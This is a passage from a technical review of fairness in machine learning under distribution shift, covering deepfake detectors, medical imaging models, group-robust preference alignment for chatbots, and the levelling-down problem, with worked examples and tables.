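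The published p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. One is about 10⁻⁹⁴, which a rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot produce. The calculation must have counted the 1,000 random resamples as separate observations. Of the five outside collections, only CheXpert records race, so at most eight of the 42 combinations involve it. The study also measures the size of the gap between groups, which can shrink because results get worse for the better-served group. Jones and colleagues, who measured accuracy in each group, found that removing demographic information helped only under particular conditions.

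Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not at the time require tests of clinical AI on outside data and relied on the developer's own assessment. They recommend that hospitals keep checking a model's results for each group after they start using it, since a model that was fair in the developer's tests may not be fair for a hospital's own patients.

### Deepfake detectors

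Deepfake detectors classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. Researchers often train them on one dataset, FaceForensics++, and test them on three others, Celeb-DF, DFD and DFDC, which contain different people and forgery methods. Performance often drops sharply on these other datasets. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes such drops as routine when the test images come from a new family of generators. The datasets came without demographic labels, so researchers added labels for gender and three racial categories, giving six groups.

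*Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with a penalty that encourages similar representations for pictures with the same label but from different groups. Adding this combination to four existing detectors made every one fairer and more accurate on all three unseen datasets. For the best of them, CADDM, the AUC on DFDC rose from 0.638 to 0.669, and an index of differences between groups fell from 2.18 to 1.46.

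The improvement therefore carried over to DFDC, but the detector still performed unequally across groups there. After the new training, the same index was only 0.12 on FaceForensics++, about a twelfth of its value on DFDC. A developer who checked only FaceForensics++ would have seen a detector that performed almost equally across groups.

Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that fairness itself causes better performance on new data. In their test, resampling the training data to favour small groups raised AUC by an average of 2.35 points over ordinary training. This is good evidence for resampling, but it does not separate the effect of fairness from other effects of resampling, such as a more varied set of faces.

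In *FairReL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their method directly with adversarial removal. They train only a small part of a large pretrained network and align the groups' average representations in that part, separately for real and fake pictures. Their method also penalises group differences more heavily in an image's broad patterns, which reflect features such as skin tone, than in its fine detail, where traces of forgery tend to appear. They set the decision threshold on FaceForensics++ and left it unchanged, as a user without new labelled data would have to.

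The disparity in the table measures how far the groups' false positive rates are from the overall rate, so lower is better. A false positive is a genuine picture that the detector marks as fake.

| Training, same base network | Celeb-DF: AUC | Celeb-DF: disparity | DFDC: AUC | DFDC: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.785 | 19.6 | 0.651 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.779 | 18.2 | 0.642 | 49.7 |
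| Aligning averages of the full representation | 0.788 | 18.0 | 0.660 | 49.2 |
| *FairReL* | 0.806 | 10.1 | 0.663 | 38.4 |

Adversarial removal made the detector slightly fairer on unseen data and slightly less accurate. *FairReL* did better on both measures, though its disparity on DFDC was still more than three times its 11.0 on FaceForensics++. An AUC of 0.66 is also too low for practical use, whatever the differences between groups.

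Lu and colleagues also compared overall alignment with label-conditional alignment. When they aligned the groups without separating real pictures from fake ones, the AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.773 on Celeb-DF and from 0.663 to 0.625 on DFDC, and the disparity rose slightly. This supports the theoretical objection to overall removal, at least for this method.

Higher accuracy on new data did not guarantee fairness. GenD, a detector designed to work on unseen forgeries, had the highest overall AUC on DFDC, at 0.669, but a disparity of 50.8. It performed better than *FairReL* for white men and white women but worse for the other four groups.

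Balanced data may also help. *FairForensics* (2026) reports that training on a set with balanced combinations of demographic attributes made detectors fairer when the demographic mix of the test data changed. Such a change in proportions is easier to prepare for than a new kind of forgery.

### Medical foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes keeping performance fair across different data distributions as a fundamental challenge, and says that these models lacked comprehensive fairness benchmarks. Tests since then are informative but mostly indirect.

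*FairLLaVA* (2026) adapts a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. On PadChest, it had much smaller gaps between age and gender groups than LLaVA-Rad, the best-performing alternative, with about the same overall quality. On MIMIC-CXR, several other models, including general-purpose ones, had small gaps because their reports were considerably worse overall. Results on two collections suggest that the method is not tied to one hospital's images. Showing that fairness transfers requires a single trained model to keep its small gaps when moved from one collection to the other.

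*FairGen*, the generator of synthetic medical images, was also tested on three outside collections of skin images, brain scans and chest X-rays. Accuracy remained competitive, but the fairness measures gave conflicting results, and no method was best on all of them. The paper describes this as transfer between benchmarks, not clinical validation.

Equipment may matter more than demographics when a model is used at a new hospital. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found mostly small differences in AUC by age, sex and race in a model for brain scans. The main exceptions were differences between scanner manufacturers for two types of scan. Most of the pretraining images came from Siemens scanners. If a hospital that serves mainly one group uses another make of scanner, its patients could get worse results even though the model performs equally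 well for that group elsewhere.

Fairness can also be lost when a model is reused for a new task, which happens more often with foundation models than with ordinary networks. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained representations to be fair while predicting one outcome, then reused them to predict others. For outcomes only weakly related to the first, these representations sometimes produced larger differences between groups than representations with no fairness training.

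## Groups that disagree about the right answer

For some tasks, no fact determines the right answer. A patient either has a collapsed lung or does not, even if the records are wrong, but a comment that one group of readers finds toxic may seem harmless to another. People who compare two chatbot answers may also consistently prefer different ones. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which such preferences vary with race, age and gender.

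This is a different kind of shift from the four described earlier, which assume that the core features of an input mean the same thing for everyone. Here, the probability of label y for the same input x depends on which group is judging:

$$P(y\mid x, g=1)\neq P(y\mid x, g=2).$$

If the mix of groups changes between training and use, the best single answer can change too, although nobody has changed their mind.

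### Why more data cannot remove the error

Suppose 70% of raters always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer answer B. A model that doesn't know who is asking gives A a probability p. Its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Worst-group training lowers p further, until the two groups have the same loss.

| Training | Probability of A | Loss, those who prefer A | Loss, those who prefer B | Average loss |
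|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Worst group | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Told each rater's group | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Collecting more ratings would estimate the 70% preference for A more precisely, but the error would remain because one prediction has to serve two groups that want different things. Worst-group training can only change how the error is divided between them. If the model has to choose an answer, always choosing A gives the second group what it wants 0% of the time. Tossing a coin raises that to 50%, and no other rule that ignores the group does better for whichever group is worse off.

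Chatbot developers meet this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score r for each answer, usually by assuming that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Further training adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving far from its starting behaviour.

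A single reward model averages the raters' preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, the resulting chatbot falls short of one trained for a particular group. Their lower bound on the shortfall rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters falls. They also trained reward models on comparisons from two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4, varying the ratio between the groups.

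| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2 to 1, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly less well than a coin toss would.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the idea of group DRO to preferences. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

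$$\ell=-\ln\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this training, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the start h is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, h is ln 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

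The method minimises the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}[\ell].$$

It adjusts a weight α_g for each group as group DRO does, but it draws examples at their natural frequency, so it has to correct for group size. If N_g of the N examples come from group g, the update after an example from that group, before the usual rescaling, is

$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\alpha_g\exp\!\Big(\eta_\alpha\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big).$$

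The step for the model's parameters is proportional to α_g N/N_g.

In simulations with two groups, the method usually had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary or reweighted training. Its lead over reweighting was small when the groups differed only in size, and larger when one group's comparisons were also harder to learn, which fixed weights based on size cannot correct. In some of the simulations, a version with a squared loss overfitted and chose worse answers than its ordinary counterpart.

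The main experiment adapted Gemma-2B, a small language model, to survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country supplied between 309 and 712 questions, for a total of 2,539, so the size correction multiplied the loss by 8.2 for China and 3.6 for Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was chosen at random from the others. Averaged over five runs, the squared-loss version had lower worst-country loss and higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary training, and its losses were more even across countries. Ramesh and colleagues show these gains in charts but don't give exact figures.

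The experiment is weaker evidence about disagreement than it appears, because every prompt named the country. The model could therefore give different answers for Nigeria and Japan, as in the last row of the first table, instead of one compromise answer for both. The extra weight went to two countries that the model had performed poorly on from the start. Using the most popular option as the correct answer also ignores disagreement within each country.

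The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In that algorithm, a "group" is a set of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this comparison is a problem when people's preferences differ, and proposes a modified version of the algorithm.

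### Max-min reward training

Chakraborty and colleagues keep the reward model but train one for each group. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, then looks for the chatbot whose lowest group reward is as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}[r_g(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The algorithm doesn't need group labels. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with two groups of simulated raters, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. Real people are probably less consistent than simulated raters. The developer also has to choose the number of groups.

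The researchers compared the resulting chatbots with the original model, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. In one of three pairs of groups, the max-min chatbot won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. The chatbot trained with a single reward model won 55.1% and 45.1% when that reward model learned from a 10-to-1 mix of raters, and 56.0% and 52.0% when it learned from equal numbers. The equal-numbers result is the fairer comparison, because the max-min model apparently learned from equal numbers too.

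Max-min training works best when some answer satisfies both groups. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. Training with a single reward model produced long, positive reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. In the example with answers A and B, neither answer satisfies both groups.

Rewards are also hard to compare across groups. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions. But it could change which group has the lowest reward. Without a common scale, the max-min objective may favour a group that is not the worst served.

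Scarce data is again a problem when groups are small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different proportions and found that the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before max-min training served it nearly as well as the majority. With less, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate. They instead give all the reward models a shared layer, which learns from everyone's comparisons, followed by a few weights specific to each group. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with max-min training. This method reduces the error caused by scarce data but does not resolve the disagreement between groups. *MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training is unstable when objectives compete, and computationally demanding because it needs several reward models.

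A developer can also look for a compromise after training. *DARC* (2026) scores candidate answers by their average rating minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose 70% of people rate A at 1 and the rest rate it at 0, while everyone rates a third answer, C, at 0.6. A has the higher average, 0.7, but a standard deviation of 0.46. If the penalty is half the standard deviation, A scores 0.47 and C is chosen because it still scores 0.6.

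### Different answers for different groups

When a chatbot has information about its users, it can give different users different answers. The simplest approach is to train a separate model for each group, which works if the groups don't overlap and each has enough data. But people belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with very few members.

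Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that takes all of a user's groups into account. They aim to ensure that no fixed mixture of answers is much more popular than the model's answers within any listed group. They describe this guarantee as stronger than that of Ramesh and colleagues because it applies to every group, not only the worst-off one. The model's performance for each group is also judged against what a single mixture could achieve for that group, so a group that is hard to please does not dominate training. The number of preference comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

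One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mixture would have given on average 1.08 times the benefit that the method gave, and 1.28 times the benefit from Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for one mixture to suit the whole population. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a chatbot could write.

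Unlike group DRO, this approach requires the user's group membership during use as well as training. It also cannot resolve disagreements over decisions that apply to everyone. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, so if two groups of readers disagree about whether it is toxic, one group will be dissatisfied.

### Adapting to a group from a few answers

In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether a model could adapt to groups not used to train it. They used two surveys, one with 500 questions and 22 American groups, defined by attributes such as income, race and political ideology, and one with 2,554 questions and 14 countries. A small network attached to a language model takes a group's answers to some of the questions and predicts its answers to the rest. The researchers trained this network on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups. For each held-out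 group, they gave it the answers to 15 or 20 questions without updating its parameters.

The new method predicted the held-out groups' answers better than any alternative. Its average alignment score, which measures the similarity between predicted and actual answers, was 7.1% higher than the best alternative's for the American groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. Fine-tuning a separate model for each group on the same few questions worked better than describing the group in the prompt. Separate reward models did worse than separate fine-tuning, possibly because they overfitted. Putting the sample answers in the prompt produced worse predictions than giving the language model no information about the group.

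The test with countries is more convincing than the one with American groups, which overlap. People in a held-out income group may also belong to a racial group used in training. In both tests, an "answer" is the share of a whole group that chose each option, so 15 answers may represent hundreds of people. All the questions were multiple-choice and in English. An average over held-out groups can also hide a group for which the method works poorly.

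More recent work adapts models that write free text. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) trains a model on preferences in several languages so that it can adapt quickly to another. With 100 comparisons in French, results were about the same whether or not the training languages were related to French, but they varied enough between runs to hide a modest effect. *FaST* (2025) adapts to individuals instead of groups, which avoids treating everyone in a group as alike. On one dataset, its preference model remained accurate with as few as 16 examples.

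### Does a small group get too much influence?

In the example, worst-group training gives the 30% who prefer B as much influence as the 70% who prefer A. If only 1% preferred B, average-loss training would give A a probability of 0.99, but worst-group training would still give 0.5, raising the loss for the other 99% from 0.01 to 0.69. The worst-group objective doesn't depend on group size, so a tiny group with extreme views can shift the model as much as a large one. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms instead justify maximising people's average utility.

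Chakraborty and colleagues appeal instead to the egalitarian rule that a society should raise the utility of its worst-off member. Defenders of worst-group training can also question whether ordinary training reflects the majority's view. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training a reward model on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors combines their preferences by a hidden rule, and the result does not represent society's view.

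The majority's choice also doesn't always give the highest average utility, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose the 70% value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the 30% value A at 0.1 and B at 1.0. The average is 0.45 for A and 0.65 for B, so B is better on the utilitarian standard even though most people prefer A. Brodkey and colleagues note that if people always choose the answer they like more, the strength of their preferences can't be inferred from comparisons.

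A developer can also choose a point between the two objectives. Ramesh and colleagues propose minimising

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_gL_g+\chi\max_gL_g,$$

where L_g is the loss of group g, μ_g is a fixed weight and χ runs from 0 to 1. In the 70/30 example, with μ_g equal to each group's share, χ = 0.2 gives A a probability of 0.56 and the groups losses of 0.58 and 0.82. From about χ = 0.29 upwards, the result is the same as with full worst-group training, so even a modest setting can give a minority equal influence.

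*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. Maximising the average benefit can leave some groups below an acceptable minimum even when the budget is large enough for every group to reach it. Giving those groups more weight can correct this. The weights make the developer's priorities explicit, but someone still has to choose them.

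To handle extreme groups, *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, proposes applying a fixed floor before combining any preferences. If B were an abusive answer, the floor would exclude it no matter how many people wanted it. The paper acknowledges that this rules out many preferences people really have. A floor limits the damage an extreme group can do, but it doesn't help choose between two acceptable answers, and it gives considerable power to whoever sets it.

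## What the other groups lose

A network may be able to serve its worst-off group better without serving other people worse. Researchers often assume that it can't, but their assumption depends on three premises, each of which holds for only some systems: one model of limited capacity serves everyone, that model already performs as well as it can, and the groups need different decision rules.

### The Pareto frontier

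The model in the earlier example errs on 4% of a majority group, which makes up 90% of the population, and on 24% of a minority group. A developer might be able to replace it with one of three other models.

| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 4% | 24% | 6.0% | 20 points |
| Levelled down | 24% | 24% | 24.0% | 0 points |
| Trade | 7% | 15% | 7.8% | 8 points |
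| Gain for both | 3% | 20% | 4.7% | 17 points |

Levelling down closes the gap by giving 180 more of every 900 majority patients a wrong answer, without helping any minority patient. Trading majority accuracy for minority accuracy instead prevents 9 errors in the minority and causes 27 in the majority among 1,000 people.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one:

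$$R_g(\theta')\le R_g(\theta)\ \text{for every } g,\qquad R_g(\theta')<R_g(\theta)\ \text{for some } g.$$

The Pareto frontier is the set of available models that no other available model dominates. Here, the model that makes a trade between the groups and the model that improves results for both are on the frontier. The current model is not, because the second of these is better for everyone. Without that second model, the current one would be on the frontier, and any improvement for the minority would make results worse for the majority. More data or a better network can make new models available and so move the frontier.

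Some studies plot a different frontier, between overall performance and the size of the gap. Yang and colleagues did this for skin images and found that most models, including those trained on average loss, balanced the two well. But such a plot can make levelling down look efficient. The levelled-down model in the table has the smallest gap, so it would count as one of the best compromises.

### One model and two decision rules

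Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from one measurement, spread evenly between 0 and 10. In the first group, everyone above 5 is ill, and in the second, everyone above 3. If the model can only apply one threshold T between 3 and 5, its error is

$$\frac{5-T}{10}\ \text{in the first group},\qquad \frac{T-3}{10}\ \text{in the second}.$$

The two rates always add up to 20%, so improving one group's rate by a percentage point worsens the other's by the same amount. The conflict disappears if both groups become ill at the same level, or if the model can tell the groups apart and use a threshold for each. The frontier then shrinks to a single point, where the model serves each group as well as possible. A model that falls short of that point can improve for one group without getting worse for the other.

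Large networks can usually learn different rules for different groups, because they can fit nearly all their training images and can often infer sex, age or race from an X-ray. The strong penalties and early stopping used with group DRO limit what the network can fit, which may be one reason the network's average accuracy tends to fall.

A developer can also give each group its own part of a network. In *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) added group-specific modules, called experts, to a network that diagnoses skin disease. They report substantially higher accuracy than earlier fairness methods, with similar fairness. Separation is a disadvantage when data are scarce, though, because a group's own module learns less from other groups' examples. This may be why Pfohl and colleagues found no general gain from separate models.

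Using different decision rules for different groups does not always require different networks. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier on the frozen features of a pretrained network. At each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model's AUC differed significantly between race groups. But when all patients shared one threshold, false positive rates differed significantly between these groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding.

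The models therefore ranked patients about equally well within each race group but gave some groups higher scores overall. A hospital could change one group's threshold without retraining the network or changing decisions about other groups. Within that group, fewer false alarms would mean more missed cases, because the group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this remedy. They could also have missed small differences in AUC, since only 552 of their test patients were Hispanic or Latino.

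Separate thresholds for each race require the hospital to know a patient's race and use it in a decision. Choosing thresholds for different X-ray views may be an alternative. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial difference in missed diagnoses this way.

Sometimes groups compete for a limited resource outside the model. If a hospital can offer only 100 follow-up scans, giving one more to a minority patient leaves one fewer for everyone else, however accurate the network is. By contrast, a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't use up anything another patient needs.

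### When the network could be better for everyone

The second premise, that the model already performs as well as it can, is doubtful for large image networks. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain why by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise (N) comes from disagreement about the correct label for the same image. Bias (B) is the systematic error that remains in the typical answer of networks trained on different samples. Variance (V) is the extra error that arises because each network learned from one limited sample. For groups 1 and 2, the gap is

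$$|N_1+B_1+V_1-(N_2+B_2+V_2)|.$$

A small model cannot fit everyone, so much of its error is bias and already appears in the training data. A developer can shift that error between groups by changing their weights. A large image network makes almost no training errors, and most image datasets keep only one label per picture, so the noise and bias terms nearly vanish. The gap is then about

$$|V_1-V_2|.$$

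Variance usually falls as the training data become larger and more varied, so better data for the minority group can reduce its error without raising the majority group's.

To test this, Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces from CelebA. They used a generative network to represent each photograph as a point, then sampled points between similar photographs with the same label. With 10,000 real training images and groups defined by gender, the synthetic faces raised average accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and worst-group accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, without any need to favour the group with lower accuracy.

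These gains are tiny. In a related comparison, the synthetic faces raised accuracy but lowered the share of positive cases that the classifiers found. The gender gap in that share also widened, from 23.2 to 24.7 percentage points. In medicine, finding a smaller share of positive cases while accuracy rises could mean fewer false alarms but more missed patients. A developer who looked only at the gender gap would have rejected the change, even though it made the classifier more accurate for both genders.

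The trade-off appeared again when the groups combined gender with the correct label. With 160,000 images, a version that kept adding faces from whichever group was doing worst raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. As in the tests of TabPFN, this is partly because the groups are defined by label, so predicting one label more often moves errors from one group to another.

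### Fairness methods that help nobody

Zietlow and colleagues also used CelebA to compare existing fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial removal and penalties on unequal error rates. Averaged over 13 classification tasks, with groups defined by gender, every method lowered accuracy for both the worst-served group and the better-served one, and the gaps shrank because the better-served group lost more.

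When a network makes almost no training errors, a penalty on unequal training errors has little to correct, but it can still disturb training and make the network worse on new images. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* shows that a smaller gap proves little, because a developer could get one by replacing some predictions with coin tosses. If half the current model's answers were coin tosses, its error rates would rise from 4% and 24% to 27% and 37%, and the gap would fall from 20 points to 10. If all of them were, both error rates would be 50% and the gap would be zero.

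*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that equality constraints encourage levelling down, so it is not always an accident of training. Its example is a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients, which could satisfy an equality constraint by missing more cases among other patients too.

The screening figures used earlier illustrate the two steps. The model misses 18 of 180 ill people in the majority (10%) and 8 of 20 in the minority (40%). A developer first reclassifies as ill the minority patients whom the model narrowly classified as healthy, which reduces the missed cases to 5 of 20 (25%) but adds some false alarms. If any further reduction would cause too many false alarms, the developer can close the remaining 15-point gap only by making the model miss 45 ill majority patients instead of 18, and those 27 additional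 missed cases would not help any minority patients.

A computer program may choose the second step because an equality constraint does not specify the level at which the groups should be equal. Among all the models that satisfy the constraint, the program looks for the most accurate. Suppose the groups contain equal numbers of ill people, the predicted risks are correct, and the program flags everyone above 50%. It has three ways to narrow the gap in missed cases:

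| Change | Expected extra errors | Expected change in cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a minority patient with a risk of 45% | 0.10 | 0.45 more in the minority |
| Flag a minority patient with a risk of 30% | 0.40 | 0.30 more in the minority |
| Clear a majority patient with a risk of 55% | 0.10 | 0.55 fewer in the majority |

Clearing the majority patient narrows the gap most for the least loss of accuracy, but it is the only change that makes a missed cancer more likely. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that the most accurate way for a well-calibrated classifier to meet such a fairness constraint is to help the disadvantaged group and harm the advantaged one.

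They also ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap narrowed because one group's rate rose and the other's fell. They concede that this does not prove levelling down, since the second group's loss may have been necessary for the first group's gain. Fairness studies often report only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell whether levelling down occurred.

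### The cost of equal thresholds

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured what happens to the worst-served group when a developer chooses thresholds for each group so that false positive and false negative rates both match across groups. The audit used four prediction tasks from US census surveys, including income and employment.

Overall accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, and so did accuracy in the worst-served combination of race and sex. The worst-served combination sometimes changed after the method was applied, but when Tomar tracked each combination separately, the losses were no more concentrated than chance would explain. Tomar concludes that the method levelled down.

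Much of this happens because both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate must match across groups. Suppose that, with false alarms at 10%, a model can find 90% of ill people in one group but only 70% in another. To match both rates while keeping false alarms at 10%, it has to find 70% in each group, so its better ranking in the first group benefits no one.

The 13.3-point loss in ordinary accuracy overstates the damage, however, because the method was meant to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases found and the share of negative cases cleared. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst-served group.

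An auditor would also have rejected most of these models. When threshold adjustment narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, overall accuracy was within one point of ordinary training in only 1.7% of cases. In that 1.7%, Tomar could not distinguish the rate of harm to combined race and sex groups from run-to-run variation in ordinary training.

The models were logistic regressions, with random forests (a kind of tree ensemble) as a check, so the figures may not apply to neural networks. They also aren't evidence against every use of separate thresholds. The chest X-ray models ranked patients about equally well in each race group, so a hospital could use separate thresholds to bring the groups' error rates closer together without degrading one group's predictions to match those of a group ranked much less accurately.

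### Fewer missed cancers in every group

In *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (2025), Zhang, Dunn and colleagues report a smaller gap and better overall performance. The study has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026).

The method, CMAC-MMD, trains a model that matches medical images to written descriptions. If S_ij is the similarity between image i and description j, the model's certainty about the image is

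$$a_i=S_{ii}-\max_{j\ne i}S_{ij},$$

the similarity to the right description minus the similarity to the closest wrong one. If the scores are 5 and 3, the certainty is 2. A negative value means that the model prefers a wrong description.

Training penalises differences between groups in the whole distribution of certainty, not only in its average. For every pair of groups, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

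$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)].$$

Here a and a′ are certainty values from group A, b and b′ are certainty values from group B, and the function k is larger for closer values. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same. The training program averages it over the pairs, multiplies it by 0.5 and adds it to the ordinary loss. Training needs group labels, but the finished model does not.

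The penalty alone would not prevent levelling down, because a model that was equally unsure about everyone would incur no penalty. The ordinary loss is needed to keep the predictions accurate.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on the 10,015 skin images in HAM10000, with six groups defined by age and sex. The gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of cancers the model found.

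| Training | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Group DRO | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Oversampling small groups | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Label-conditional adversarial removal | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| CMAC-MMD | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Compared with average-loss training, CMAC-MMD roughly halved the gap and raised the AUC. But reweighting did almost as well, so most of the improvement does not depend on the new penalty.

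The number of missed cancers in each group shows who gained.

| Group | Cancers in test set | Missed, average loss | Missed, CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 40 | 13 | 5 (38%) | 2 (15%) |
| Women 41 to 60 | 55 | 6 (11%) | 3 (5%) |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 12 (18%) | 9 (13%) |
| Men up to 40 | 8 | 3 (38%) | 2 (25%) |
| Men 41 to 60 | 66 | 10 (15%) | 9 (14%) |
| Men over 60 | 170 | 28 (16%) | 21 (12%) |

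Every group had fewer missed cancers, so this was not levelling down, but in two of the six groups the improvement was a single case, which could easily be chance. The counts also imply that the gap fell from about 0.28 to 0.20, much less than the headline fall from 0.50 to 0.26. The headline figures may average several training runs while the counts come from one, but the discrepancy is large enough to make the size of the effect uncertain.

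The results for glaucoma have a similar problem. The rise in AUC from 0.71 to 0.72 was not significant. Missed cases fell in all eight groups, from a total of 549 to 521 out of 721. The reported gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31, but the counts imply that it grew slightly, from about 0.30 to 0.32. The model still missed 72% of all cases, including 34 of the 37 among white women aged 60 or under, so it would be a poor screening test even if the gap were zero.

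On about 12,000 skin images from another collection, BCN20000, CMAC-MMD had a gap of 0.15 and an AUC of 0.76, while average-loss training had a gap of 0.23 and an AUC of 0.77. Both AUCs were far below those on HAM10000. The smaller gap is encouraging, but without each group's rate we can't tell whether the worst-served group gained or the best-served group lost. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that every group gains on images like those used in training.

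*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* reports that pretraining on synthetic chest X-rays improved classification in all demographic subgroups on every dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, however, the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-performing combinations of sex and race stayed at 0.149, so the gap alone would not show that every group had improved.

### Minimum standards and rules against harm

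A developer can replace the demand for equality with a limit on each group's error:

$$\min_\theta R(\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad R_g(\theta)\le c_g\ \text{for every group } g.$$

Under a minimum standard, c_g is a fixed limit on a group's error. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose such limits and call them "minimum rate constraints". If the screening model may miss at most 25% of ill people in any group, the developer can meet the limit by lowering the minority's miss rate, without raising the majority's.

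For a no-harm rule, c_g is the group's error under the current model, so the developer may change the model only if no group ends up worse off. The two rules can lead to different choices from the first table, and both differ from a rule that minimises the gap.

| Rule | Majority and minority error |
|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 24% and 24% |
| Lowest average error | 3% and 20% |
| Lowest worst-group error | 7% and 15% |
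| No-harm rule, then lowest average error | 3% and 20% |
| At most 16% error in each group, then lowest average error | 7% and 15% |

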